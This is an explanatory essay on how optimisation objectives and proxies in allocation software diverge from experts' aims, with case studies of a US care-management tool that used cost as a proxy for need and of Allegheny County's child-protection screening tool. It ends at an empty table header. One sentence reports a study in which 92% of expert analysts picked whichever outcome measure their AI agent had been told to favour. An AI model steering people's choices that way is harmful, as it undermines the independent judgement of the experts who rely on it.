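# When Optimisation Objectives Diverge from What Experts Intend in Decisions About People

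## How an objective becomes a decision about a person

Hospitals, welfare agencies and schools rarely have enough resources to help everyone who needs them. A care programme has more frail patients than its nurses can care for, and a housing office has more applicants than flats. Many such institutions now use software to rank the people who might receive help, or to plan that help over time. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) lists tutoring for students at risk of dropping out, public housing and early access to vaccines among the applications.

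Optimisation software needs an objective, which is a quantity, written as a formula, that the system maximises or minimises. The domain experts who rely on the system, such as doctors, caseworkers and planners, have an intended outcome, which is what they want the decision to achieve, whether or not anyone has written it down. The objective and the intended outcome can differ even when every calculation is correct, because several people are involved in translating the intended outcome into a formula.

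### From intention to effect

A health service might want to keep frail patients out of hospital by sending nurses to their homes. No database records who would stay well at home with some help, so someone has to choose a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the intended outcome. They or a colleague then write a formula around the proxy, with weights if there are several goals and a limit on how many visits the service can pay for. An optimisation program uses the formula to work out a policy, which is a rule for who gets what or what staff should do in each situation. Nothing changes for a patient until nurses and doctors follow the policy or override it.

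Different people control different steps between an objective and a decision. *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare* (Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka, 2026) draws on fieldwork in an English fall-prevention programme and on 22 earlier studies of machine learning tools in use. It reports that prediction targets often follow managers' priorities, such as long-term savings, and that managers set these targets early, far from the staff who must act on the predictions.

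Data scientists usually work out the details of the proxy, choosing from what institutions already record. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that much health data exists to support insurance billing. A figure for cost is therefore available where a figure for need is not. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare about how they pick the target label, the recorded event or amount that a model learns to predict. The interviewees cared whether the label captured the right concept, but they traded this against simplicity, expense and how easy the label was to predict. One wanted to predict heart complications in people with diabetes, found this hard, and switched to a measure of kidney function. Another applied a hard cut-off for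 predictive performance when deciding whether to continue a project, whereas standards for validity were more flexible.

AI models now take part in choosing the outcome measure too. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) cites an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts selected the measure that their AI agent had been randomly instructed to favour.

Frontline staff are at the far end of the chain. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot in which randomly selected caseworkers received a tool that recommended the best employment programme for each jobseeker, but they largely ignored it.

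### Choosing k people out of n

Suppose n people could use some help and there are k places. The limit k is the budget. Give each person i a score $v_i$, and the allocation problem is to find the set S of people that solves

$$\max_{S}\ \sum_{i\in S} v_i \qquad \text{subject to } |S|\le k.$$

If the scores are positive and no one's score depends on who else gets a place, sorting the list and taking the top $k$ solves the problem. A spreadsheet can do this, so the difficulty is in deciding what $v_i$ should measure.

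Here are five invented patients who compete for two nurse-visit places. The service wants to avoid as many days in hospital as it can.

| Patient | Predicted cost (thousands of dollars) | Chronic conditions | Hospital days a visit would avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 24 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 12 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 6 | 3 | 4 |

The three scores select different people, although each selection maximises its own score. Ranking by predicted cost gives the places to A and B, and the visits avoid 3 hospital days. Ranking by chronic conditions gives the places to C and A, and the visits avoid 6 days. Ranking by the benefit of a visit gives the places to C and E, and the visits avoid 9 days.

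Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues write the same problem for a whole population:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[u(y,\pi(x))] \qquad \text{subject to } \mathbb{E}[\pi(x)]\le\alpha.$$

Here x is what the institution has on record about a person, y is the person's outcome, $\pi(x)$ is the chance that the policy gives that person a place, $\alpha$ is the share of people the programme can serve, and the utility function u measures how good each combination of outcome and decision is. They argue that a planner has already chosen u, the data and $\alpha$ before any optimisation starts, and that these choices can matter more than the targeting rule. In the example of the five patients, the service would need four places under the cost ranking to avoid the 9 days that the benefit ranking avoids with two. A service stuck with a poor ranking could still do a lot of good by paying for more nurses.

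Other decisions come in a series. A doctor adjusts a drug several times a day; a health worker decides each week whom to phone. The standard description of such problems has a state $s_t$ (the situation at time t, for instance a patient's latest blood pressure), an action $a_t$ (a dose, or a call) and a reward function r, which gives a number to each state and action. The policy $\pi$ now says which action to take in each state, and the optimiser searches for the one with the highest expected total:

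$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

The objective uses an expectation because the same action can lead to different states. T is the horizon, where the sum of rewards ends. Because the rewards add up, an action that brings no reward today can still be right if it leads to better states later, as when a visit this week prevents a fall in week six. The drawback is that the designers have to put a number on every situation the policy might reach, including those they have not thought about.

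### Where the chain breaks

A formula can differ from what was intended without doing harm. Suppose the nurses want both to avoid hospital days and to reach people with many illnesses, so they score each patient as days avoided plus w times the number of chronic conditions. The two places go to C and E if w is below 3, and to C and A if it is above 3. If a committee meant w = 1 but wrote w = 2, the error makes no difference, at least with these patients. If it wrote w = 4 instead, a nurse visits A rather than E. Misspecification is a difference between the objective and the intended outcome that changes which policy comes out best, so only the second error qualifies.

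A formula can contain the right goals in the wrong proportions, which *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), a paper that reports experiments on deliberately faulty rewards, calls misweighting. A formula can also measure the wrong quantity. The paper's example is a city that wants less congestion and maximises average vehicle speed, when its residents care about how long their commute takes. The best-known medical case is the use of health cost in place of health need. The wrong quantity can also come from the way a formula combines results across people. *OptArgus* (2026), a work on errors in machine-written optimisation models, gives the example of a refrigerated-delivery firm that wants its longest route to be short, so that no load gets warm, while the code minimises the total distance of all routes. *OptArgus* notes that the solver still runs and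 returns an answer, and nothing looks wrong.

An objective can leave out a goal entirely. Nurse visits may give exhausted relatives a rest, but the table above has no column for relatives, so their rest has a weight of zero in every ranking. More generally, Liu and colleagues point out that putting goals into numbers emphasises some and leaves others out.

The formula may also cover too short a period, too small an area or too narrow a population. If it counts only one month of benefit, a visit that teaches a patient to manage diabetes for ten years gets credit for one month. Conversely, Reinmund and colleagues note that child-protection workers may attend to immediate danger while their tool predicts referrals over a longer period. Pan and colleagues give the example of a city that monitors traffic only on its highways and so pushes congestion into local streets. One of the data scientists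 Guerdan and colleagues interviewed was building a model to flag coeliac disease among everyone who came to a general clinic. It predicted test results accurately, but the patients with test results were those who had already looked ill to a doctor, and the clinic wanted to find those who did not. The team could not solve this problem and dropped the project.

### Risk is not benefit

A subtler substitution is to rank people by how badly they will do without help, when the aim is to give help where it does most good. Write Y(0) for the hospital days a patient would have without a visit and Y(1) for the days with one. The two scores are

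$$\text{risk: } \mathbb{E}[Y(0)\mid x] \qquad\qquad \text{benefit: } \mathbb{E}[Y(0)-Y(1)\mid x].$$

A nurse might reduce Patient A's time in hospital from forty days to thirty-nine, so the patient is at very high risk but would benefit very little from the nurse.

Liu and colleagues explain the difference with two examples. A person deciding whether to take an umbrella needs only a forecast, because everyone knows what an umbrella does in the rain. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug needs to know how it will affect this patient, which a forecast of the illness does not show. Institutions often use the forecast anyway because they can estimate risk from old records. Sharma and Wilder (2024) explain in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* that estimating benefit properly tends to need a randomised trial, because nobody ever observes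 the same person's outcome both without the intervention, Y(0), and with it, Y(1).

The choice of objective mattered a great deal in one field experiment. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) analysed a study of over 53,000 students at the City University of New York, in which randomly chosen students received reminders to renew their financial aid. In the 2017 data, about 36.5% would have filed on time without reminders. Sending reminders to the half of students least likely to file would have raised this to around 38.5%, which is worse than picking the same number of students at random. Sending them to the half with the largest estimated effect would have raised it to 41.2%. The likely explanation is that a text message is a weak prompt and works on people who were already close to filing.

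*The High-benefit Approach* (Inoue, 2025) reports a similar result in medicine, from a re-analysis of a large blood-pressure trial. Intensive treatment cut cardiovascular risk by 1.65 percentage points among people selected for high blood pressure, and by 9.36 points among people selected for high estimated benefit. That work has not yet compared the two selection rules in a new trial, so the size of the gap warrants some caution.

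Sharma and Wilder's comparison is the broadest, covering five randomised trials on subjects from cash grants in India to class sizes in Tennessee. In most of the trials, higher-risk people benefited more on average, but risk left much of the variation in benefit unexplained. Ranking people by estimated benefit did substantially better than ranking by risk when the estimates were good, even with some bias in them, and even for a policymaker who gives extra weight to the worst-off. However, the data collected in most of the trials were not enough to produce estimates that good, so the researchers had to give the model part of the outcomes in advance. Ranking by risk may therefore be the best an agency can do with the data it has.

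An institution that ranks people by risk may also be doing exactly what it intends. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues describe a utility function that counts one point for each place that goes to somebody among the worst-off, whatever happens to that person afterwards. For an institution that holds that view of fairness, ranking by risk is the correct policy. Judging whether the ranking is a misspecification therefore requires knowing the institution's aim as well as the formula.

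### A wrong objective and a wrong prediction

All of these failures differ from ordinary prediction error. Even with perfect cost forecasts for the five patients, ranking by cost gives the places to A and B, and the visits avoid only 3 days. If the service instead ranks by benefit but predicts 1 day avoided for E when the truth is 4, the places go to C and B, and the visits avoid 7 days. More data on E would correct that prediction, but more data on costs would not improve the first result, because the cost forecasts were already perfect. *Structural Alignment for Reliable Industrial AI* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that if an optimisation problem is badly posed, a better optimiser finds a more polished version of the wrong answer.

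Nor is it enough for a proxy to correlate with the aim. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), in a passage on proxies, puts the point in symbols. For a proxy M and a target V,

$$\pi^\star\in\arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[M]\ \not\Rightarrow\ \pi^\star\in\arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[V],$$

even where M and V rise together in past data. Among the five patients, chronic conditions and days avoided have a correlation of about 0.6, which many analysts would find encouraging. Ranking by conditions still gives up a third of the achievable benefit. Accuracy figures are no help in spotting this, because they compare predictions with the recorded target; strong prediction of that target, as *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) has it, does not establish that the target represents the intended concept.

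Some errors that look like bad prediction come from choosing the wrong target. Past records show what happened to people after staff made decisions about them. A patient who did well because of intensive care is recorded simply as having done well. A model that learns from all the records estimates $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x]$, the average outcome under past decisions, when the intended target is $\mathbb{E}[Y(0)\mid x]$, the average outcome without the intervention. It will therefore tend to mark as low-risk the people who did well because they received the intervention. Zhang and Coston propose training only on people who did not receive it. This relies on two strong assumptions, that such people exist for every kind of case and that the records contain everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome.

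They then checked whether AI models would apply the remedy when writing the analysis themselves. When the request gave no hint, none of the six earlier models applied it in the child-welfare and healthcare tasks. Five newer models applied it in 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of healthcare responses. When the request spelled out the target, the assumption and the procedure, the rate was 99–100%. The models could evidently write the correct code, but they needed the request to state what the analyst wanted.

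### What experts intend

That statement can be hard to get from people, too, because experts disagree with one another. Liu and colleagues quote two pieces of guidance on supervised release, under which a defendant awaiting trial goes home on conditions. The first is that conditions should be the least restrictive that will reasonably secure court appearance and public safety. The second is that scarce resources should go to the people least likely to succeed. If supervision does little to help those people, no formula can satisfy both.

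Experts also know things they have never put into words. Clinicians, for example, rely on how a patient looks, which the record does not contain. Kong, Kim and colleagues, who have built allocation systems for health and security agencies, write in *Generative AI for Social Impact* (2025) that field staff's tacit knowledge rarely makes it into objectives or training data. They also write that priorities change while a system is in use, for instance when an Olympic Games changes where air marshals need to be.

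The experts are mostly not the people on the list. Liu and colleagues observe that decision-makers can act on a recommendation or set it aside, while the people it concerns can only respond, appeal or contest it. A formula that matched the nurses' intentions exactly could still leave out something that patient E would have mentioned if asked.

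## US care programmes: health cost used in place of health need

Many American health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex health needs dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help with coordinating treatment. Because these programmes are expensive, health systems rely on software to choose the patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (*Science*, 2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used tools. They cite industry estimates that tools of this kind score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

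### Why the builders chose cost

Health systems want to give places in care programmes to the patients who will benefit most. Benefit is hard to estimate, so they assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most and try to predict need instead. The tool treats cost as a proxy for need. It takes a year of insurance claims, including a patient's age, sex, diagnoses, drugs and past costs, and predicts the patient's total medical spending in the following year. It does not use race.

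There were good reasons to pick cost. The programme exists partly to save money, and it can save more on patients whose care is about to become expensive. Sicker people also receive more care on average, and insurers already hold accurate records of what they paid for it. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used tools, including this one, it measured their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals and government agencies have built similar tools.

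The trouble is that spending records the care people received, and some people receive less care than others who are equally ill. Suppose that patients in group g receive $a_g$ dollars of care a year for each chronic condition. A patient with h conditions then costs

$$c=a_g h, \qquad\text{so}\qquad h=\frac{c}{a_g}.$$

When two groups of patients cost the same, the group that receives less care per condition is sicker. In a hypothetical example, one group receives \$8,000 of care per condition and another receives \$6,000. A perfect cost forecast would give the same score to a patient with three conditions in the first group and a patient with four in the second, because each will cost \$24,000.

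Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost \$1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The gap was \$1,144 after controlling for specific illnesses, so part of the larger figure reflects which illnesses people had. Black patients also had lower spending on specialists and inpatient surgery, and higher spending on emergency visits and dialysis.

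All of these patients had insurance, so a lack of cover cannot explain the gap. The paper suggests that poverty contributes, because poorer patients may struggle with transport, childcare or time off work. It also lists discrimination and Black patients' lower trust in the health system as possible causes. In a trial the paper cites, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care.

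### The audit

The researchers studied a large academic hospital's primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. Of these patients, 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as white. The researchers had each patient's score, insurance claims and health records, including laboratory results. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for enrolment in its programme. For patients above the 55th percentile, it asked the primary care doctor to consider whether the programme would help.

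The first comparison was between predicted and actual cost. Write R for the score and C for the next year's cost. A score is calibrated across the two groups if

$$\mathbb{E}[C\mid R=r,\text{Black}]=\mathbb{E}[C\mid R=r,\text{white}]$$

at every score r. The tool came close. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost \$5,147 on average and white patients \$4,995. In the top 5% of scores the figures were \$35,541 and \$34,059. An auditor who stopped here would have passed the tool.

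The researchers then replaced C with H, a measure of health. They mainly used the number of active chronic conditions. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and white patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%.

A count of diagnoses is a crude measure, so the researchers also compared biomarkers, which are physical measurements such as blood pressure and blood sugar. Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol, than white patients with the same score. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Using results from other studies, the researchers estimate that these two differences correspond to differences in mortality of 7.6% and 30% respectively.

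To see how this affected places in the programme, the researchers simulated a correction. They replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The 46.5% figure, the study's best-known result, shows how large the health gap was, but a better model would not necessarily select a group with that composition. The simulation used each patient's recorded conditions, which no model could know in advance. It also swapped patients in only one direction, so a very sick white patient below the threshold never gained a place.

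### Retraining on other labels

A second experiment comes closer to what a health system could do. The researchers trained three new models on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The models differed only in their target label. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (spending on emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up in the year. For each model, the table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of predicted risk.

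| Target label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label, but none did badly on the others. The models differed much more in whom they selected, and the Black share of the selected group nearly doubled between the first row and the last. A developer who compared the three models only on accuracy would have had little reason to think the choice between them mattered.

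Doctors had a say in who joined, so they could in principle have corrected the ranking. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the programme had enrolled the same proportion of patients at each score but chosen them at random, the figure would have been 18.3%. According to the paper, doctors redressed a small part of the bias, but in its test the difference between the two figures was not statistically significant (P = 0.83). Choosing the patients with the most predicted conditions at each score would have raised the share of Black patients to 26.9%. Doctors may not have been free to do this, because enrolment also depended on administrative rules, such as which practice a patient attended.

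Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer after finishing their analysis. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The two teams then changed the model's label to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and kept its inputs and training process the same. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758. This was a test on existing records, and the paper does not report what happened to patients under a revised tool.

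### What the method needs

Auditors can use the same method on other scoring systems. They compare groups at the same score, using a second measure that is closer to the intended outcome, and then retrain the model on each of several labels to see whom each version selects. An agency could do this with a child-protection tool that predicts foster placement if it had some other record of harm to children.

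That second record is the hardest to obtain. *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical decision tools before use, sets three conditions for a measure of need. The measure must not be derived from the training label or the features used to build that label. A clinician must be able to defend it as a measure of need rather than of how much care people use. It must come from outside the data that feed the model. If no available measure meets all three conditions, the framework treats the result as informative only and does not fail the tool because of it.

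By these standards, the biomarkers in the *Science* study are stronger evidence than the count of conditions. The count is based on diagnosis codes from health records, which overlap with the diagnosis codes the tool uses from insurance claims. The claims data do not include blood test results. The audit's findings also depend on the programme having had little effect on the health measures. Otherwise, the sickest enrolled patients might have looked healthier because of the help they received. The researchers ran several checks that ruled out a large effect within the year.

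Outside researchers also need to see the label, the scores and the later outcomes together, which they seldom can because companies usually keep these tools private. Here the hospital's data contained all three. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported that eight large health insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment on the findings.

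*AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* (2026) argues that the developer and the health system should have audited the proxy themselves, under independent supervision, before putting the tool into use, and that linked claims and clinical data would have exposed the problem. It adds that some effects appear only after deployment. Even if the tool offers places fairly, people may be less likely to enrol if they distrust the health system or do not speak the caller's language.

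### Would the sickest patients benefit most?

Selecting patients by illness instead of cost avoids using cost as a measure of need, but it still uses need as a measure of benefit. In the trials that Sharma and Wilder compared, risk only partly predicted benefit.

The *Science* paper reports that care management programmes do not reduce costs overall. They mainly prevent sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. This makes avoidable cost a plausible label, since it counts the kind of event that the programme can prevent.

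In the table above, the patients selected on chronic conditions account for 18.2% of avoidable costs, compared with 21.5% for those selected on avoidable cost itself. Selecting on conditions therefore captures about 15% less emergency and hospital spending, and no more than selecting on total cost does. A health system that mainly wants to prevent crises would have reason to choose avoidable cost, although a smaller share of the patients selected this way are Black (21.0%, against 26.7% with the conditions label). One that wants to focus more on the sickest people would prefer the conditions label.

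Avoidable cost includes every emergency visit and hospital stay, whether or not a nurse could have prevented it, so it does not measure benefit from the programme either. The researchers' data record how sick patients were and how much their care cost, but not whose health improved because they had a place in the programme.

A health system could measure the programme's benefit by assigning some places at random among eligible patients, then comparing the later hospital stays of those who got a place and those who did not. A cheaper option would be to compare patients just above the automatic threshold with those just below it, who should be similar in most other ways. This comparison would measure the benefit only for people near the threshold, so it could not show whether places should go to a different kind of patient instead.

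### Illness that nobody has recorded

Records of chronic conditions, like costs, also depend on how much care a person receives, because a condition is recorded only after a clinician has diagnosed it. Black patients in the study had more emergency visits than white patients (0.35 a year against 0.19) but fewer outpatient visits (4.31 against 4.94), despite being sicker. If they also had more undiagnosed illness, the audit understated the gap in health, and a model trained on diagnoses would still rank some of them too low. Biomarkers only partly solve this problem, because a patient who never visits has no test results.

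*A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) simulates this kind of selection. In the simulation, which draws on earlier literature, factors such as race, income, education, housing and insurance influence who appears in health records.

One possible remedy is to measure people's health directly. *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026) uses in-person measurements from the Oregon Health Insurance Experiment, including blood pressure, blood sugar and depression scores, to correct a biased recorded outcome. The researchers added the bias themselves to check the correction against a known answer, and real under-diagnosis may follow a pattern that is harder to correct. A health system would also have to pay to assess people who do not normally come in, though a modest random sample might be enough to show whether its records are missing many sick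 people.

### Later studies

Recent work has mostly supported or extended the finding. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) compares the same kinds of label using a different statistic, based on how easily a model can learn from each group's data. Among patients at high predicted risk, black and white patients differed clearly when the label was total cost, but the difference was not statistically significant when the label was chronic conditions. Among lower-risk patients, differences between racial groups remained significant even with the chronic conditions label.

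Making a model better at predicting cost can lead it to place more Black and Hispanic people in the lowest-cost group. *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare* (2026) compares a new model, Franklin, with an established one, HCC. Among Black beneficiaries, Franklin explained 48% of the variation in cost (on a logarithmic scale) and HCC explained 14%. Franklin placed 15.8% of Black and 22.9% of Hispanic beneficiaries in the tenth of people with the lowest predicted costs, compared with 10.1% and 12.2% under HCC. Franklin's shares were close to those for actual spending, where 16.0% of Black and 23.1% of Hispanic beneficiaries were in the lowest tenth.

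Risk adjustment is meant to match payments to expected costs, so cost is a defensible label for it. If a care programme used the same model to choose patients, its more accurate cost predictions would move more Black and Hispanic people to the bottom of the list.

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) revisits the care-management case to examine which risk factors a model should use. More inputs are not always better when the label is a proxy. For example, the distance to the nearest clinic might improve a forecast of spending because people who live far away go less often, but a model that used it would give those people lower scores than equally ill people who live nearby.

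Some audits still compare a model's predictions only with the label it was trained to predict. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (2025) describes a model at UC Davis Health that predicts hospital stays and emergency visits to find patients for care management. The team compared predicted with actual visits by race, gender and neighbourhood. This comparison can reveal groups for whom the model predicts badly, but it cannot reveal a fault in the label, and the cost-based tool passed the equivalent test despite its faulty label.

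### What US rules require

US rules require healthcare providers to look for discrimination in decision tools, but not to run the kind of audit that found this problem. The main provision is a rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. The rule (Federal Register, 2024) applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools". According to *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*, a guide by the law firm Crowell & Moring, these include tools that determine eligibility for care, and even paper flowcharts.

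Since May 2025, providers have had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools have inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. The tool in the *Science* study left out race but used age and sex, so this duty would have covered it. Providers do not have to look for tools with none of these inputs, even those that also use cost in place of need, although the general ban on discrimination still applies. The rule does not prescribe a particular test, so a provider could stop after finding that a tool predicts cost accurately for each group.

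Enforcement of the rule is uncertain. The American College of Radiology noted that a reorganisation at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the removal of online guidance had made the department's intentions less clear. A federal court struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity in October 2025, but HHS said in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the protections for race, age and disability.

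In July 2026 the department changed related regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. LeadingAge, an association of service providers for older people, reports that the change removes liability for practices that have a discriminatory effect but no discriminatory purpose. The care-management tool was biased in this way, since its makers had excluded race and chosen cost for ordinary business reasons. Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so the change may weaken the duty concerning decision tools, though this is legally unsettled.

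Providers will also lose a source of information about the tools they buy. Since January 2025, certified health-record software with a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about the tool, including its intended use, its training data and how the developer validated it. *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a rule from ONC, the federal office that oversees health-record software, cuts back these certification requirements. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the requirement to supply the 31 facts ends on 28 December 2026. ONC argued that clinicians rarely read them. Some opponents replied that the main readers were the hospital staff who buy tools and check their safety. Those staff will have to use their contracts to ask for this information.

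## Child-protection screening in Allegheny County: when caseworkers disagree with the score

Child-protection workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, often decide against their software's recommendation, whereas doctors in the US care programmes did little to correct a ranking based on cost. Several research teams have studied when and why the Allegheny workers do so.

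When a teacher, doctor or relative calls to report a worry about a child, the county must either investigate the family or close the report. State law requires an investigation when the report alleges abuse, but most reports allege neglect, and for these the county can choose. Call screeners used to rely on professional judgement alone. Since August 2016 they have also used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a model that produces a score from 1 to 20 using county records on everyone named in the report, including child-welfare, jail and juvenile probation records. The screener then recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides.

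According to a review of research on the tool by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the default decision is "investigate" when a household with a child under 16 scores 18 or more. The default is "do not investigate" when the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven. Supervisors can override either default and regularly do. The investigator who visits the family never sees the score.

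### What the model predicts and what workers judge

For each child on a report, the model estimates

$$p=P(R=1\mid x,\ \text{investigated}),$$

where x is what the county has on record and R = 1 if a court orders the child's removal from home within two years. The tool sorts these probabilities into twenty equal bands, so a score of 20 puts a child in the top 5%. The screener sees only the highest score among the children on the report.

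The first version had a second target label: whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. The screen showed the higher of the two scores. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) explain in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* why they dropped this label in the second version, which came into use in late 2018. Repeated calls could come from a custody dispute, and reports were the most racially disproportionate stage of the process. Screeners' disagreement with the score also helped to change the objective, as they found that calls with high scores on this label often did not seem to need an investigation.

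Removal is also a proxy, and the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) explains why the designers chose it. They would have liked to estimate the harm a child would suffer if the county did nothing, but the county had already intervened in about half of the reports in its records by investigating them. Deaths and critical injuries are more objective, but only 21 of the children reported between April 2010 and February 2015 had died or been critically injured more than 50 days after the report. For neglect, the records contained no meaningful finding of whether maltreatment had occurred. Removal at least indicates that staff feared for a child enough to take them from home.

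Workers have to judge more than the tool predicts. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, report that screeners assess both safety and risk before they run the tool. Safety concerns harm in the immediate future, while risk concerns conditions that make later maltreatment more likely. What the caller reports matters a great deal for safety. If a neighbour says that a toddler is alone in a flat tonight, no jail record will show that danger. The first version of the tool did not use the allegation, but the second includes it as an input.

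The designers reasoned that screeners already concentrate on the present crisis, so they intended the tool to complement screeners' judgement with a long-term forecast. This makes sense while the score is one piece of information among several. But once a score of 18 sets the default to "investigate", the county is treating a high chance of removal as a reason to act. If the chance of removal differs from the danger to the child, that difference can change which families get a visit.

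### A period of wrong scores

For more than a year after the launch, some scores were wrong because database queries returned zeros for facts that were in the records, and the model used those zeros in its calculations. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen, in a sample of 11,802 reports on which workers had a choice.

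The tool changed which reports workers investigated. They still investigated about 45% of reports overall, but after the launch the rate rose from 58% to 71% among those whose correct score was high enough to make investigation the default. Workers also overrode some of the tool's flags, investigating 66% of all reports it flagged for mandatory investigation and 57% of those it flagged by mistake.

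Workers were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. After visiting, investigators opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores should have been higher and for 15% of the others.

Workers could still look up the original records, which were correct, and had learned to read them before the tool existed. They probably noticed much of what the model would have used if its inputs had been right. These overrides are therefore good evidence that workers can catch a wrong prediction. They provide little evidence about whether removal is the right thing to predict, because the study mostly measures workers' performance by how closely they matched the model's corrected score.

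### Racial disparity with and without discretion

Cheng and colleagues asked what would have happened if the tool had decided alone, by investigating every child with a score of 15 or more. In their first analysis, this rule produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the investigation rates for Black and white children, against 9 points for workers using the tool. The county then sent corrected data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, ran the numbers again:

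| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone, score of 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Workers with the tool, 2016–18 | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Workers before the tool, 2015–16 | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |

The comparison is slightly biased against the tool, because the rule would investigate more children than the workers did. But a much stricter rule, investigating only children whose scores triggered the mandatory flag, would reach about a quarter of all children and still have a gap of 11.7 points. Workers' discretion led to a smaller gap than either rule would have.

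A narrower gap does not necessarily mean better decisions. If Black children in the county face more danger on average, for instance because more of them are poor, equal rates would leave some of them without help. Accuracy would be a better test, but Cheng and colleagues could measure it only against later removals and repeat reports, and the results depended on the data. In the first analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. In the second, the figures were 48.4% and 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. They also object to the comparison because the workers were not trying to predict the outcome that the tool predicts.

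### Workers' own explanations

In 2021, Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors at the agency. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a GroupLens post about the study, describes one worker who checked a family's criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse and said that a prison term from ten years earlier had no bearing on the present.

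For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) also observed and interviewed the county's screeners. According to the Department of Human Services' review, they found that workers used details of the allegation to reason about cause and effect in the family, and used that reasoning to decide whether to trust the score. The workers did not know which records the tool used or how it weighted them, so some reran it with slightly different data to find out. Some felt pressure to follow the score or were reluctant to do the extra work required to disagree with it, so accepting a score did not always mean agreeing with it.

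Workers' explanations for disagreeing with the score also call for caution. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded the middle of the range. When their decision differed from the score, they said that the algorithm gave too much weight to history and lacked context. The study describes this as rationalising the difference. The criticisms may be correct, but a worker who sincerely believes them may still have reached the decision for other reasons.

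### What an override can mean

A supervisor who closes a report that scored 19 may have noticed a fault in the objective, but the decision could have other explanations, and each needs a different check.

| Explanation | Invented example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
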